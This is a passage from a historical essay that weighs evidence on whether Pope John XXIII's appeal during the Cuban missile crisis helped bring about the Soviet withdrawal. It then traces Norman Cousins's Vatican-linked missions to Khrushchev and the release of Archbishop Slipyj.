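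These results make Morlion's reasoning credible, but they apply only loosely to October 1962. The participants were members of the public giving opinions, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev had advisers, intelligence reports and a great deal to lose. Kennedy's reply to the proposal Morlion relayed also shows the limits of a neutral author's influence, since he welcomed the pope's involvement but not the terms.

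U Thant's similar proposal had much the same reception. Zaria Vostoka (1962), the Communist Party's Russian-language daily in Soviet Georgia, printed the correspondence on its front page on 27 October. U Thant asked both sides to suspend the arms shipments and the quarantine for two or three weeks while they talked. Khrushchev agreed, replying that the proposal served the interests of peace. Kennedy answered only that his ambassador was ready to discuss preliminary arrangements. In both cases, each leader responded much as his interests would predict, even though the proposal came from outside.

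The broadcast appeal also contained no terms for Khrushchev to accept, apart from the general request to keep negotiating. The settlement he accepted on 28 October came out of direct exchanges with Kennedy, the source that reactive devaluation predicts he would trust least. Nor is everyone in Moscow likely to have seen the pope as neutral, since Soviet officials had long treated the Holy See as part of the Western camp. The behaviour of the Israeli hawks also suggests that hardliners can distrust a peace proposal even when it comes from their own side. Reactive devaluation therefore does little to explain the withdrawal, although it is a good reason for the calls from Andover.

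### The cost of attacking first

In Cousins's summary, the pope reminded political leaders of their clear obligation to avoid steps that could lead to a "human holocaust", and told them the fate of all the world's peoples was at stake. The official text from Jean XXIII is less direct. Even so, a leader who attacked after such a plea would have had to explain to the world why he had ignored it.

Kennedy was more exposed to this pressure than Khrushchev. He was a Catholic with millions of Catholic voters, and an American attack on Cuba was the most likely way for the fighting to start. But he had already decided against a surprise air strike before the pope spoke. The appeal might have discouraged him from attacking later in the week, but there is no known record of his advisers discussing it.

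It is also unclear that discouraging an American attack would have hastened a Soviet retreat. If Khrushchev withdrew partly because he feared such an attack, anything that made it less likely gave him more time to hold out. A moral appeal could therefore have made the crisis safer without ending it sooner. That would still have been useful, but it is different from giving Khrushchev "a way out".

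Khrushchev did use language similar to the pope's afterwards. In December he told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that he did not regard the responsibility the party had given him as a licence to help destroy the human race. But he had just faced nuclear war, and had reason to fear it even without the pope's appeal.

### Praise for the leader who gives way

Rychlak's argument depends mainly on the pope's praise, and the text of the appeal partly supports it. The pope called continued negotiation a "loyal and open" attitude and blessed all the "artisans" of peace. He praised talking but did not say that either side should yield. His explicit promise to speak well of statesmen who avoid war came at his audience the day before.

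Modern survey experiments suggest that how a leader presents a concession can matter. *A Preference for War* (Trager 2024) used a randomised experiment on a large national sample of American adults to study how ideas of fairness affect public approval. Trager argues that leaders have less incentive to accept a settlement that appears imposed on them, and that aggressive public rhetoric therefore makes it harder for an adversary to compromise. Kennedy used such rhetoric when he demanded on television that the missiles be removed. The pope's appeal gave Khrushchev something other than Kennedy's demand to which he could say he was responding.

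*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) comes closer to the Soviet case because it concerns a one-party state. In a 2015 survey, Quek and Johnston presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict with Japan and tested several ways leaders might reduce public pressure to fight. Accepting United Nations mediation and invoking China's "peaceful identity" both seemed to make backing down easier, while American military threats risked making the public more hostile. If Soviet citizens in 1962 reacted the same way, a peace appeal from outside would have been more useful to Khrushchev than the American threats that accompanied it.

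Khrushchev had to worry about his colleagues in the party leadership and his critics in other communist states, above all China, rather than voters. When Cousins visited Korneichuk, a playwright and friend of Khrushchev, in a Moscow hospital in December, Korneichuk told him that Khrushchev's supporters regarded the withdrawal as statesmanship, but that others were reserving judgement until it led to specific agreements with the United States. A Soviet contact named Zhukov also told Cousins that "the Chairman has to have some results for his policy". Zhukov talked about helping Khrushchev to "save face", but he did so when he was asking the Americans to accept a United Nations flag over Western forces in West Berlin.

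Khrushchev did need to justify his retreat, as Rychlak's argument requires. But the doubters wanted concessions from Washington, and praise from Rome seems unlikely to have satisfied them. It was even less likely to sway Chinese communists, who accused Khrushchev of betraying Marxist-Leninist ideology.

Khrushchev's defence of the decision supports the same conclusion. Cousins was in the hall when Khrushchev first explained it publicly, to the Supreme Soviet. Khrushchev said that he had sent the weapons because the United States planned to invade Cuba, that the crisis had begun to get out of hand, and that he could remove the missiles because Kennedy had assured him there would be no invasion. To the Chinese taunt that America was a "paper tiger", he replied that the tiger had nuclear teeth. Cousins recorded no mention of the pope. His record of the two-hour speech may be incomplete, but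 he was in Moscow on an errand for the Vatican and had good reason to notice a tribute to John XXIII.

### How the Soviet press used the appeal

The strongest evidence from the week itself is that *Pravda* printed the appeal. The party controlled the newspaper, so someone in authority must have thought the pope's words useful. Rychlak thinks the editors were preparing Soviet readers for a withdrawal.

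They may equally have been trying to embarrass Washington. Soviet newspapers that week presented the United States as the aggressor and the Soviet Union as the side willing to talk, and a papal call for negotiation suited that story whether or not Khrushchev intended to give way. *Zaria Vostoka* used U Thant's letter this way, setting it beside Khrushchev's prompt acceptance, and on 28 October it carried a letter to Kennedy under a headline calling the letter testimony to the Soviet state's love of peace.

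The pope does not appear on the front page of 27 October, although the editors took an article about the Georgian tea harvest from the issue of *Pravda* that carried his appeal. This proves little, because they could have printed his message on an inside page or the day before. But it suggests that U Thant, who had addressed Khrushchev by name and received an answer, was at least as useful to Soviet editors as John XXIII.

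After the crisis a Soviet publication went further and annoyed the Vatican. According to Cousins, it ran a prominent item that praised the pope's call for peace and interpreted it as proof that he was turning against the West, and the United States in particular. Cousins raised the item with Khrushchev in December and warned that the Vatican would have to dissociate itself from such interpretations if they continued. Khrushchev said he had not seen the item and that it did not represent his view or his government's. He asked Cousins to convey his regrets and complained about "bumble heads" in important news jobs.

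An American government record made soon afterwards confirms the complaint. Before returning to Moscow in April 1963, Cousins told the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, about his earlier trip, and Rusk wrote a secret note of the conversation. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records that the Vatican was "very upset by the distortion" of its statements in Soviet propaganda. On its instructions, Cousins told Khrushchev that it would be a great mistake to see the statements as a move away from the West. Khrushchev answered that some of his journalists "don't know how to handle good news" and that his propagandists were too doctrinaire.

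This episode partly supports both sides of the argument. Soviet propagandists valued the pope's words enough to keep using them after the missiles had gone, but they used them to show that the pope had moved towards Moscow, not that Khrushchev had yielded to a plea for peace.

### Khrushchev's testimony

Khrushchev's own remarks about the appeal are the most direct evidence that it mattered to him. He made them to Cousins at the Kremlin in December 1962, about seven weeks after the crisis. After asking about the pope's health, he said that John XXIII had made "a big contribution to world peace" during the crisis. He called the appeal "a real ray of light" and said he was grateful for it. In the part of the interview that Cousins published as a second instalment, he also said he would like to express his appreciation to the pope and asked for suggestions.

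Khrushchev's words are warm, and he seems to have raised the subject himself, but we have them secondhand. He spoke in Russian, the interpreter Oleg Bykov translated his words into English, and Cousins published them in 1971, after Khrushchev had died. The published text of Rusk's memorandum does not contain the "ray of light", but this is weak evidence against the quotation because the editors omitted more than six paragraphs about the Vatican mission.

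The memorandum does show that the context of a remark could change when Cousins retold the story. In Rusk's note, the line about journalists and good news is a reply to the Vatican's complaint. In Cousins's 1971 version, it is part of a story about a radio announcer who wrongly reported that Khrushchev and the Yugoslav leader, Tito, had settled all their differences. The discrepancy is small, since in the later version Khrushchev also mentions the Tito story when he apologises for the press item. The substance of Cousins's account is therefore more reliable than its exact wording or order.

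Khrushchev also had reasons to be generous with his praise. He wanted better relations with the Vatican and a treaty banning nuclear tests, and he knew that Cousins would report to the pope and to Kennedy. He had just withdrawn his missiles and stood to gain if others remembered the episode as a victory for peace. The praise was not entirely new either. He had already complimented John XXIII on his work for peace in the 1961 birthday greeting.

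Even if every word is accurate, Khrushchev did not say that the appeal had influenced his decision, and he could have been grateful for the encouragement even if it changed nothing. John XXIII made no larger claim when Cousins saw him in Rome a few days later. He said he was glad that the appeal had received prominent attention in the Soviet Union, and called this "a good sign".

Defenders of the pope's role can answer several of these objections. Vatican officials had insisted on total secrecy, and Cousins kept the conversation out of print for almost nine years, so Khrushchev was not performing for the public. He also acted on his gratitude. When Cousins asked him to free Archbishop Slipyj, he objected that this would lead to newspaper stories about communist torture, but released Slipyj within weeks. Time's *Pope Meets Communist* reported that he had instructed the Soviet members of the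 Balzan Foundation, which awards an international peace prize, to vote for John XXIII. Khrushchev told Cousins in 1963 that he kept a papal medallion on his desk and played with it in front of party officials until they asked what it was.

Critics cite Khrushchev's wish to look like a peacemaker as a reason to distrust his praise for the pope. The best reply is that Rychlak's argument depends on that same wish. If Khrushchev cared about appearing as a man of peace, a pope who offered to honour peacemakers had something he wanted.

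This reply makes it more plausible that the appeal was useful to Khrushchev, most likely in presenting a decision he had other reasons to make. But the gifts, the prize and the release of Slipyj all came after the missiles had left Cuba, when he was also seeking a test ban and better relations with the West. They are equally consistent with his first seeing the pope's value in November. Showing that the appeal affected the decision itself would require evidence that Khrushchev or his colleagues took it into account before 28 October.

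## The case that the missiles would have gone without it

Notes survive from the sessions of 25, 27 and 28 October at which Khrushchev and his colleagues in the Presidium, the top decision-making body of the Soviet Communist Party, worked out the terms for removing the missiles. If the Soviet leaders took the pope's appeal into account before 28 October, some trace of it might appear there. These notes are the strongest evidence for those who think the crisis would have ended much the same way without the pope.

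### The Presidium on 25 October

Two officials took notes at the Presidium meeting on 25 October, the day of the Pope's broadcast. In Aleksei Serov's version, published as the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962), Khrushchev told his colleagues that the Americans wanted the missile installations dismantled and that "perhaps this will need to be done". In return he wanted firm guarantees that the United States would not attack Cuba. He talked about removing the R-12s, the medium-range missiles already on the island, and leaving the other missiles there. Everyone present supported him.

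Vladimir Malin, who ran the department that kept the party's records, took shorter notes, published as *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962). He also recorded that Khrushchev would let United Nations inspectors verify the dismantling. Khrushchev had therefore described the main terms of the public settlement to his colleagues three days before the withdrawal. He had not yet offered them to Kennedy, and seems to have meant to wait for a suitable moment.

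Serov's notes support Rychlak on one point, that Khrushchev cared how a retreat would look. He insisted that removing the missiles would be neither capitulation nor cowardice. But he already had his own explanation, that the missiles had made Cuba the focus of the world's attention and an American guarantee would protect the island for another two or three years. He gave the Supreme Soviet much the same defence in December.

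Neither official recorded what time the session took place. The Presidium approved a reply to U Thant that day, and *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009), a study of U Thant's part in the crisis, reports that it reached New York at about 3:30 p.m., or 10:30 p.m. in Moscow. The session must have taken place between then and around midnight Moscow time at the start of the day, when U Thant's message went out. The pope's broadcast, at noon in Rome, was at 2 p.m. in Moscow, so the Presidium could have met before or after it.

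Khrushchev could also have seen the text before the broadcast. According to Crisis Magazine, the Vatican delivered it to both embassies the day before, although the pope was reportedly still working on it until midnight. If the Soviet embassy in Rome cabled it overnight, it could have reached Moscow by morning. Messenger of Saint Anthony gives a time for Khrushchev's approval that would be 9 a.m. in Moscow if the magazine meant Rome time, but no other source supports this. So Khrushchev may have read the appeal before he spoke to the Presidium, though nothing in either set of notes suggests that he had.

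The movements of Soviet ships are better evidence that Khrushchev was already retreating. According to a CIA report written during the crisis, the ships that turned back did so around noon Washington time on 23 October, on urgent orders from Moscow. That was 17 hours after Kennedy's speech and a day before U Thant's first message. Capovilla did not mention a papal message until 24 October. Khrushchev had therefore begun to avoid a clash at sea before U Thant or the pope addressed him.

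The most immediate danger, a battle at the quarantine line, had eased before the pope spoke. On 24 October, Kennedy's advisers heard that six Soviet ships had stopped. *And after we've struck Cuba*, in the London Review of Books, dates the end of the real crisis to that day. That is too early, because the missiles were still in Cuba and the most dangerous day was yet to come.

### The sessions of 27 and 28 October

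On 27 October the Soviet leaders increased their demands. In the notes published as *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), they reasoned that the Americans would probably not invade Cuba, although nobody could guarantee it, and that the Soviet Union would "end up victorious" if it could also get rid of the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan. Khrushchev dictated a new letter to Kennedy, and the Presidium ordered it broadcast at 5 p.m. The Soviets soon dropped the demand about Pakistan but kept the one about Turkey.

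The next day Khrushchev gave way. Malin's brief record, *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), shows Khrushchev reporting an order to strike back if the Americans attacked, followed by the words "We agree to dismantle the missile installations." He then dictated letters to Kennedy and Castro.

The pope, the Vatican and the appeal do not appear in any of these notes, though several other outsiders do. U Thant came up at all three sessions. On 25 October the Presidium also discussed a Security Council resolution from Ghana and the United Arab Republic. On 27 October it dealt with a telegram in which the Soviet ambassador in Brazil passed on Brazilian ideas for a settlement, and on 28 October it considered asking the Red Cross to inspect Soviet ships. The note-takers evidently recorded third parties when the leaders had business with them, so the pope's absence suggests that nobody put his message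 on the agenda.

The pope's absence from the notes does not prove that nobody had his message in mind, because the notes are fragmentary. Serov left out the reply to U Thant, which Malin recorded. Malin's notes for 28 October omit a speech, quoted by Dorn and Pauk from later historians, in which Khrushchev told the Presidium that it faced "the danger of war and of nuclear catastrophe" and must retreat. The notes would also be more likely to mention U Thant than the pope, because U Thant had asked for an answer and the Presidium had to agree on one. The pope had asked a general question of conscience, which Khrushchev could welcome without consulting anybody.

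### U Thant's two messages

U Thant, a Burmese diplomat, had held his post since November 1961. After Kennedy's speech, almost half of the United Nations' members, most of them nonaligned countries, urged him to step in. On 24 October he sent Kennedy and Khrushchev identical messages proposing a pause in both the shipments and the quarantine. This was in effect the exchange Morlion had relayed from Andover, with a time limit added. He also offered his services.

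The table lists his exchanges alongside the pope's broadcast. The time of the broadcast comes from Capovilla's notes, and the other times come from Dorn and Pauk.

| New York and Washington | Moscow | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October, by 5 p.m. | Midnight | U Thant sends his first messages. |
| 24 October, 11:15 p.m. | 25 October, 6:15 a.m. | Kennedy suggests asking U Thant for a second message. |
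| 25 October, 2 a.m. | 9 a.m. | The State Department cables the wording to New York. |
| 25 October, 7 a.m. | 2 p.m. | Vatican Radio broadcasts the appeal. |
| 25 October, 10:30 a.m. | 5:30 p.m. | The American ambassador hands U Thant the wording. |
| 25 October, 2:26 p.m. | 9:26 p.m. | U Thant sends his second messages. |
| 25 October, about 3:30 p.m. | 10:30 p.m. | Khrushchev's acceptance of the first message arrives. |
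| 26 October, morning | Afternoon or early evening | Khrushchev's acceptance of the second message arrives. |

U Thant's first message was poorly received. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, asked him to delay it for 24 hours, and he refused. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Kennedy that it was "a very dangerous message". The Americans objected to it for the same reason they had objected to the terms from Andover, and because it was public, they also feared pressure to comply. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, who had no instructions from Moscow, complained to U Thant that he had not condemned the blockade.

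That evening Kennedy received a harsh letter in which Khrushchev refused to tell Soviet captains to obey the American navy. But Kennedy knew that many of the ships had already turned back. At 11:15 p.m. he telephoned George Ball, the under secretary of state, and said he wanted the Soviets to be able to stop their shipments "without looking like they completely crawled down". He wondered whether a message through U Thant could give them "a way out", the phrase Crisis Magazine later used for the pope's appeal.

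Stevenson got U Thant out of bed around midnight, and U Thant agreed. The next morning Stevenson handed him a single typed page, which Dorn and Pauk later found in the United Nations archives with the time of delivery noted in the corner. It was a request for U Thant to express concern that Soviet ships might challenge the quarantine and that a clash would ruin the chance of talks. He was then to express hope that the ships would stay away for a limited time, and confidence that the United States would meanwhile avoid a confrontation.

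U Thant sent Khrushchev these points almost word for word, as his own. He also asked Kennedy to keep American ships from confronting Soviet ones, and Kennedy formally accepted the request. Harlan Cleveland, an assistant secretary of state, later said that American officials had drafted that message too.

Khrushchev agreed to both of U Thant's messages in writing. In *N.S. Khrushchov's Reply on U Thant's Appeal* (Khrushchev, 1962), he called the situation "highly dangerous" and asked for the United Nations to get involved immediately. According to Malin, the Presidium had rejected a Foreign Ministry draft and wanted something brief: "We agree with your proposal." In his reply to the second message, Khrushchev said he had ordered Soviet ships to stay out of the interception area, but only for a short time.

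Kennedy's answer to the first message was more guarded. In the State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between McGeorge Bundy and Ball, October 25* (1962), Bundy, the national security adviser, passed on Kennedy's request to delete a phrase about giving the parties time, because it might suggest that he would accept a pause. According to the memorandum, the draft was still being revised at 3:30 p.m., but Dorn and Pauk write that the finished reply went out at 2:19 p.m., so at least one of these times is probably wrong.

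This is the best-documented case in the crisis of a third party giving a leader a way out. One can trace the second message from Kennedy's idea to the typed page, then to U Thant's telegram and Khrushchev's acceptance. Morlion had hoped that a papal proposal would work in the same way, but no comparable chain of evidence survives for the pope's role. Kennedy also turned to U Thant on the same day that, by Cousins's account, he had welcomed the pope's offer of help. U Thant could exchange telegrams with both leaders and ask for specific ships to stop, while the pope had just dropped his only specific terms.

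### How much U Thant changed

U Thant's influence is clearest on the American side. At about 6 p.m. on 25 October Kennedy told Macmillan that he did not want a fight with a Russian ship while U Thant seemed to be arranging for the Soviets to stay away. The next morning Secretary of State Rusk argued for giving U Thant's talks another 24 hours before extending the quarantine to fuel. He made a similar argument against using flares for night reconnaissance over Cuba.

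U Thant's influence on Khrushchev is harder to show. Stevenson told a Senate committee in 1963 that U Thant's intervention had diverted the Soviet ships, but many of them had changed course the day before his first message. *Soviets Continue to Seek Abandonment of Quarantine While Missiles Stay* (Hilsman 1962), an American intelligence note of 25 October, reported that apparently only tankers were still heading for Cuba. Khrushchev therefore gave up little by accepting the second message, and one tanker, the *Grozny*, was still approaching the quarantine line on 27 October. At that day's Presidium session, someone doubted that the correspondence with U Thant could hold the Americans back.

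U Thant may have had more effect on the terms of the settlement. On the night of 24 October he suggested in the Security Council that the missiles might leave if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. It was already 25 October in Moscow, and the Presidium approved the same trade later that day. U Thant pressed the idea on Stevenson and Rusk on 26 October. He said he took it from a speech by the Cuban president, Osvaldo Dorticós, on 8 October. The historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow have suggested that it may have come from Khrushchev, through a Soviet official in New York. If they are right, both leaders used U Thant to put forward proposals they did not want to make themselves.

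U Thant remained useful after 28 October. He flew to Havana two days later, and Kennedy suspended the quarantine for the visit. Castro refused United Nations inspection but agreed to return the body of the American pilot. The Soviet general in charge of the missiles gave U Thant a timetable for dismantling them.

It is unclear what the appeal could have added, since it came after U Thant's first message and asked for less. Even in *Pravda* it shared the issue with U Thant's letter and Khrushchev's acceptance, which the editors put on the front page under the headline "Reason Must Triumph", as Dorn and Pauk note.

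The pope did have an audience that U Thant lacked, among Catholics in the United States, western Europe and Latin America. Because Moscow had long distrusted the Holy See, an even-handed message from Rome may also have been more striking than one from a neutral diplomat. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that the pope's appeal strengthened U Thant's, but they do not show that Khrushchev would have acted differently without it.

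### Fear of invasion and the promise on Turkey

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, thought fear had ended the crisis. In remarks quoted by HUB Scuola (2019), an Italian educational publisher, he said both leaders were frightened of what would happen if they pushed further.

The order of Soviet decisions fits this well. On 26 October Khrushchev learned that US forces were at DEFCON 2 and that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. The same day he wrote to Kennedy offering a settlement based on a promise not to invade Cuba. On 27 October, having decided that an invasion was unlikely, he also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Then a Soviet missile battery shot down an American U-2, and Castro warned that an invasion was almost inevitable and seemed to be calling for a Soviet nuclear first strike. By the morning of 28 October Khrushchev was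 telling his colleagues that they had to retreat.

His fear was reasonable. On 27 October the American military chiefs formally recommended a massive air strike on Cuba for 28 or 29 October, with preparations for an invasion. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to destroy a Soviet anti-aircraft site after the loss of the U-2, but Kennedy did not give the order.

On the evening of 27 October Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy brought a letter agreeing to promise not to invade Cuba in exchange for the removal of the Soviet missiles. He also secretly promised that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, but said the promise would lapse if the Soviets mentioned it in public. A few days later he refused to accept a letter from Khrushchev that referred to the arrangement.

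Historians reconstructing this meeting got little help from *Thirteen Days*, the memoir published under Robert Kennedy's name. Sorensen, who edited the book after Robert Kennedy's death, admitted in 1989 that he had cut the explicit deal on Turkey from the diaries. Sheldon Stern, a historian of the Kennedy tapes, argues on History News Network that the memoir is not a reliable account of the ExComm meetings either.

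Robert Kennedy's offer made withdrawal more attractive but probably did not cause it. According to Dorn and Pauk, Khrushchev called for a retreat on 28 October before Dobrynin's report of the offer arrived. Malin's notes are consistent with this, since they list the report under a continuation of the session, after the agreement to dismantle the missiles. If Kennedy's largest concession reached Khrushchev only after he had argued for withdrawal, the Pope's general plea for peace, printed in *Pravda* two days earlier, is an even less likely cause.

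Kennedy had one more plan in case Khrushchev refused, and it again relied on U Thant. On 27 October he had Rusk give a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official then at Columbia University. On a signal from Rusk, Cordier would pass it to U Thant, who would publicly propose trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. Kennedy could then have accepted a United Nations proposal instead of a Soviet demand. Khrushchev's announcement the next morning made the plan unnecessary. Still, Kennedy had twice prepared to use the secretary-general as the outsider who would help end the crisis.

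### What the White House records contain

ExComm met at 10 a.m. on 25 October, three hours after the pope's broadcast. The Miller Center, which publishes the Kennedy tapes, lists two more recorded meetings on the crisis that day. If the appeal made much impression in Washington, one of these recordings could well include a remark about it.

No such remark has appeared in the debate over the pope's role. Dorn and Pauk quote many ExComm discussions of U Thant and none of the pope, but they were studying U Thant and had no reason to look for references to the pope. The State Department's supplementary list for 25 October describes 18 documents, including conversations about U Thant, plans for an air strike and notes on Soviet shipping, and none of the descriptions mentions the pope or the Vatican. Krasikov's archive search found no sign of a discussion either.

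This is suggestive, but not a thorough check of the tapes. Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy* includes transcripts up to 28 October 1962, so anyone with access can search them for the pope's name. A search that found nothing would not be conclusive, because the Miller Center lists no recording between 11:15 a.m. and 5:05 p.m. on 24 October. If Sorensen consulted Kennedy about the call from Andover during those hours, the transcripts would not include their conversation.

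American silence about the appeal is also only indirect evidence about Khrushchev, who could have found it useful even if Kennedy's advisers ignored it completely. Historians can use the transcripts to test whether the appeal restrained Kennedy, but not whether it made the Soviet retreat easier.

### Did Khrushchev's changes of mind leave room for the pope?

Defenders of the pope can reply that Khrushchev had not made a final decision on 25 October. He had discussed removing only some of the missiles and had made no offer to Kennedy. Two days later he asked for more, and the day after that he accepted less in public. An outside appeal could have influenced him while he was still changing his mind, even if the idea of a withdrawal came before it.

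The change between 24 and 25 October is the most promising part of this argument. Khrushchev threatened to defy the quarantine in the letter Kennedy received on the evening of 24 October, but at the next day's Presidium session he was prepared to give up missiles. U Thant's message arrived in between, and the text of the pope's appeal may have too. But Khrushchev had been turning ships around since 23 October while still writing defiantly, so the contrast partly reflects the difference between what he told Kennedy and what he said in private.

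The later changes are harder to reconcile with papal influence. Khrushchev sent a conciliatory letter on 26 October, the day *Pravda* printed the appeal, but he hardened his terms the next day. If the appeal had weighed heavily with him, one would expect him to have softened them. A simpler explanation, found in the Presidium notes, is that the Soviet leaders had come to doubt that the Americans would attack. Khrushchev settled later, when an attack seemed close.

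The appeal may still have helped Khrushchev present the withdrawal, as his later gratitude suggests. But he would very probably have withdrawn the missiles without the appeal, on much the same terms, because he had proposed the trade himself and had strong reasons to accept it.

### Records that could change the answer

The most useful missing document is the Soviet embassy's cable from Rome. It should give the hour at which the appeal reached Moscow and might list the officials who received it. A copy that Khrushchev had marked before the session of 25 October would show that he knew of the appeal when he proposed the trade. The Russian Foreign Ministry's archive is the obvious place to look. The published Presidium notes come from the former party archive, now RGANI, where the working papers for the session may show when it began.

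It is harder to tell whether the appeal added anything to U Thant's messages, because that depends on Khrushchev's reasons. Any instructions to *Pravda* for its 26 October issue might help by showing whether party officials wanted to prepare readers for a withdrawal, as Rychlak thinks, or only to embarrass Washington.

A note in Sorensen's papers of the call from Andover would confirm the American half of Cousins's story. The Vatican's Secretariat of State should have records of the other half, including drafts of the appeal, a record of Morlion's calls and any reply from the Soviet embassy. More than forty years after the crisis, Dorn and Pauk found the page that Stevenson had given U Thant, so an equally revealing paper about the pope could still turn up.

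## Norman Cousins's missions between Rome, Moscow and Washington

There is better evidence that the papacy mattered after the crisis than that the pope's appeal mattered during it. Between December 1962 and April 1963, Norman Cousins twice travelled to see Khrushchev with requests from both the Vatican and Kennedy. Khrushchev freed a prisoner whose release the pope had sought, and in August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Vatican clearly helped free the prisoner, but any contribution it made to the treaty is much harder to establish.

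### The December mission

Morlion again made the first move, asking some of the Soviet delegates while still at Andover whether Moscow would consider direct contact with Rome and proposing Cousins as the messenger. They promised to inquire at home. Soon after Cousins returned to New York, Ambassador Dobrynin telephoned from Washington to say that Moscow had approved the project and suggested 14 December for a meeting with Khrushchev.

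American law restricts private citizens from negotiating with foreign governments, so Cousins, who was to act as the Vatican's messenger, consulted Kennedy's press secretary, Pierre Salinger. Kennedy raised no objection and assigned an aide, Ralph Dungan, to follow the project. He also asked to see Cousins before he left, and briefed him before the Vatican did.

According to Cousins, Kennedy expected Khrushchev to say that he wanted better relations but Washington did not, and Cousins was to correct him if he did. Kennedy called a nuclear test ban one step the two countries could take immediately, but thought Soviet leaders were too suspicious of even minimal inspection. He sent Cousins with an assurance of his good intentions and a letter with Christmas greetings for the pope, but no proposal.

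In Rome, Cardinale, the Vatican's chief of protocol, warned that all sides would probably have to repudiate the mission if it became public. He feared that China would gain influence in the communist world if Khrushchev's policy of coexistence failed. Archbishop Dell'Acqua of the Secretariat of State wanted Khrushchev to know that the pope regarded the withdrawal of the missiles as statesmanlike. He also wanted to ask Khrushchev whether the Soviet Union would welcome further papal intervention in matters of peace.

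Cardinal Augustin Bea, who was 81 and headed the Vatican's office for relations with other Christians, asked for something more definite. He thought the release of some imprisoned clergy would be a good sign, and he named the Ukrainian archbishop, Slipyj. The pope wanted Slipyj to spend his last years in a seminary and did not intend to use him for propaganda. When Cousins asked whether he should speak only for Catholics, Bea told him to raise the condition of all religions in the Soviet Union, and the treatment of Jews in particular.

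### The conversation in the Kremlin

Khrushchev received Cousins at 11 a.m., with Bykov interpreting at Cousins's request. They spent most of the meeting on the Vatican's business. Cousins asked for more Bibles and other holy books, more freedom to teach religion, the release of imprisoned clergy and an end to discrimination against Jews. Khrushchev replied that priests had been "the gendarmes of the Czar", but that he had no objection to a church that kept out of politics. He promised only to look into the supply of religious books. The charge of anti-Semitism made him impatient. He called it false and mentioned his Jewish grandson, though he agreed to read any documents Cousins sent.

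Khrushchev, who came from Ukraine and knew the case well, spoke about Slipyj for almost twenty minutes. He accused the archbishop of collaborating with the Germans during the war, though he admitted that Slipyj's defenders thought the word too strong. He wanted better relations with the Vatican but thought freeing Slipyj was the wrong way to get them because it would produce hostile headlines. Cousins answered that the Church already had plenty of material for propaganda if it wanted any, and that John XXIII had never denounced Khrushchev or his government. Khrushchev replied, "Let me think about this."

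The talk turned to Kennedy only when Cousins stood up to leave after nearly three hours. Khrushchev told him to sit down and asked after the president. When Cousins passed on the assurance, Khrushchev said he would meet Kennedy "more than halfway". He wanted a treaty against nuclear testing right away and would accept reasonable inspection, but not "all sorts of snooping that has nothing to do with the test ban". He then spoke at length about his fear of a rearmed Germany.

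Before he and Cousins parted, Khrushchev wrote Christmas greetings by hand on official stationery to the pope and the Kennedys. It struck Cousins that the head of an atheist party mentioned the holy days in his note to the pope. Khrushchev also invited Morlion to Moscow, adding that he need not take off his priest's clothes.

Cousins flew back to Rome the next morning. Dell'Acqua, who drew the boldest conclusion from Cousins's report, wanted the pope to do more to bring governments together, and soon, because Khrushchev might have to abandon coexistence if it brought no results. He was especially concerned about a test ban treaty. John XXIII, who had been too ill to see Cousins on the outward journey, received him this time. The pope said he was studying Russian and would not feel awkward if Khrushchev were sitting in the room. He asked whether Slipyj would be freed, and said much depended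 on "keeping open and strengthening all possible lines of communication".

The pope gave Cousins two medallions, one for himself and one to award to anyone he thought deserving. Popes did not decorate heads of state, so the pope left the choice to Cousins, who later sent the second medallion to Khrushchev. Cousins also carried home a silver icon, the pope's Christmas present to the Kennedys.

### Cousins's story and Rusk's note

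The Office of the Historian has published Rusk's note of what Cousins told him, which was written eight years before this version of the story. Several details match, including Khrushchev's joke that neither he nor the pope would convert the other, "but stranger things" had happened, and his remark that Lenin forgave his enemies while Stalin killed his friends. Rusk wrote for a closed file and had no reason to embellish the conversation, so these matches are good evidence that Cousins reported much of it faithfully.

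Cousins and Rusk described Cousins's standing differently. In his published account, Cousins said he told Khrushchev that he came in a private capacity and not as the pope's official emissary. Rusk wrote that Cousins went "to put certain questions to Khrushchev on behalf of the Vatican" and delivered one complaint on its instructions. Both descriptions are probably accurate. Cardinale wanted a mission that the Vatican could disown, and sending its requests through a private citizen made that possible.

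A more important difference concerns the test ban. In the published part of Rusk's note, Cousins discussed it with Zhukov, whom Khrushchev had asked him to see again. Zhukov named nuclear testing, Berlin and outer space as the subjects on which agreement might be possible. The published part does not include Khrushchev's own remarks about the test ban, so his promise to meet Kennedy "more than halfway" rests on Cousins's word. Khrushchev did, however, write to Kennedy in a similar spirit within days.

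Rusk's note also has a problem with dates. According to the note, Zhukov complained that Kennedy had rejected a Soviet offer of three inspections and three automatic seismic stations. But Khrushchev set out his offer in a letter of 19 December, after Cousins had left Moscow, and Kennedy answered it on 28 December. Either Zhukov complained later, or Cousins or Rusk added later news to the December conversation. The note is valuable for checking Cousins's account, but it is not a reliable record of what Soviet officials told him in December.

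Cousins's own dates need the same care. He wrote that he left for Rome on 1 December, but given his itinerary, that would put the Kremlin meeting about a week before the date Dobrynin had suggested. A departure around 10 December fits better. His retellings also became neater with time. In the 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Khrushchev asks why he should free Slipyj, Cousins replies that it would be the decent thing to do, and Khrushchev sees the point. In the 1971 version, which is less satisfying and more believable, Khrushchev ends the discussion unconvinced.

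### The release of Josyf Slipyj

Two days after Cousins returned to New York, Dobrynin told him that the Soviet government was releasing Slipyj at Khrushchev's direct request. Cousins called Cardinale in Rome from the nearest telephone booth, in the lobby of a trade union's headquarters.

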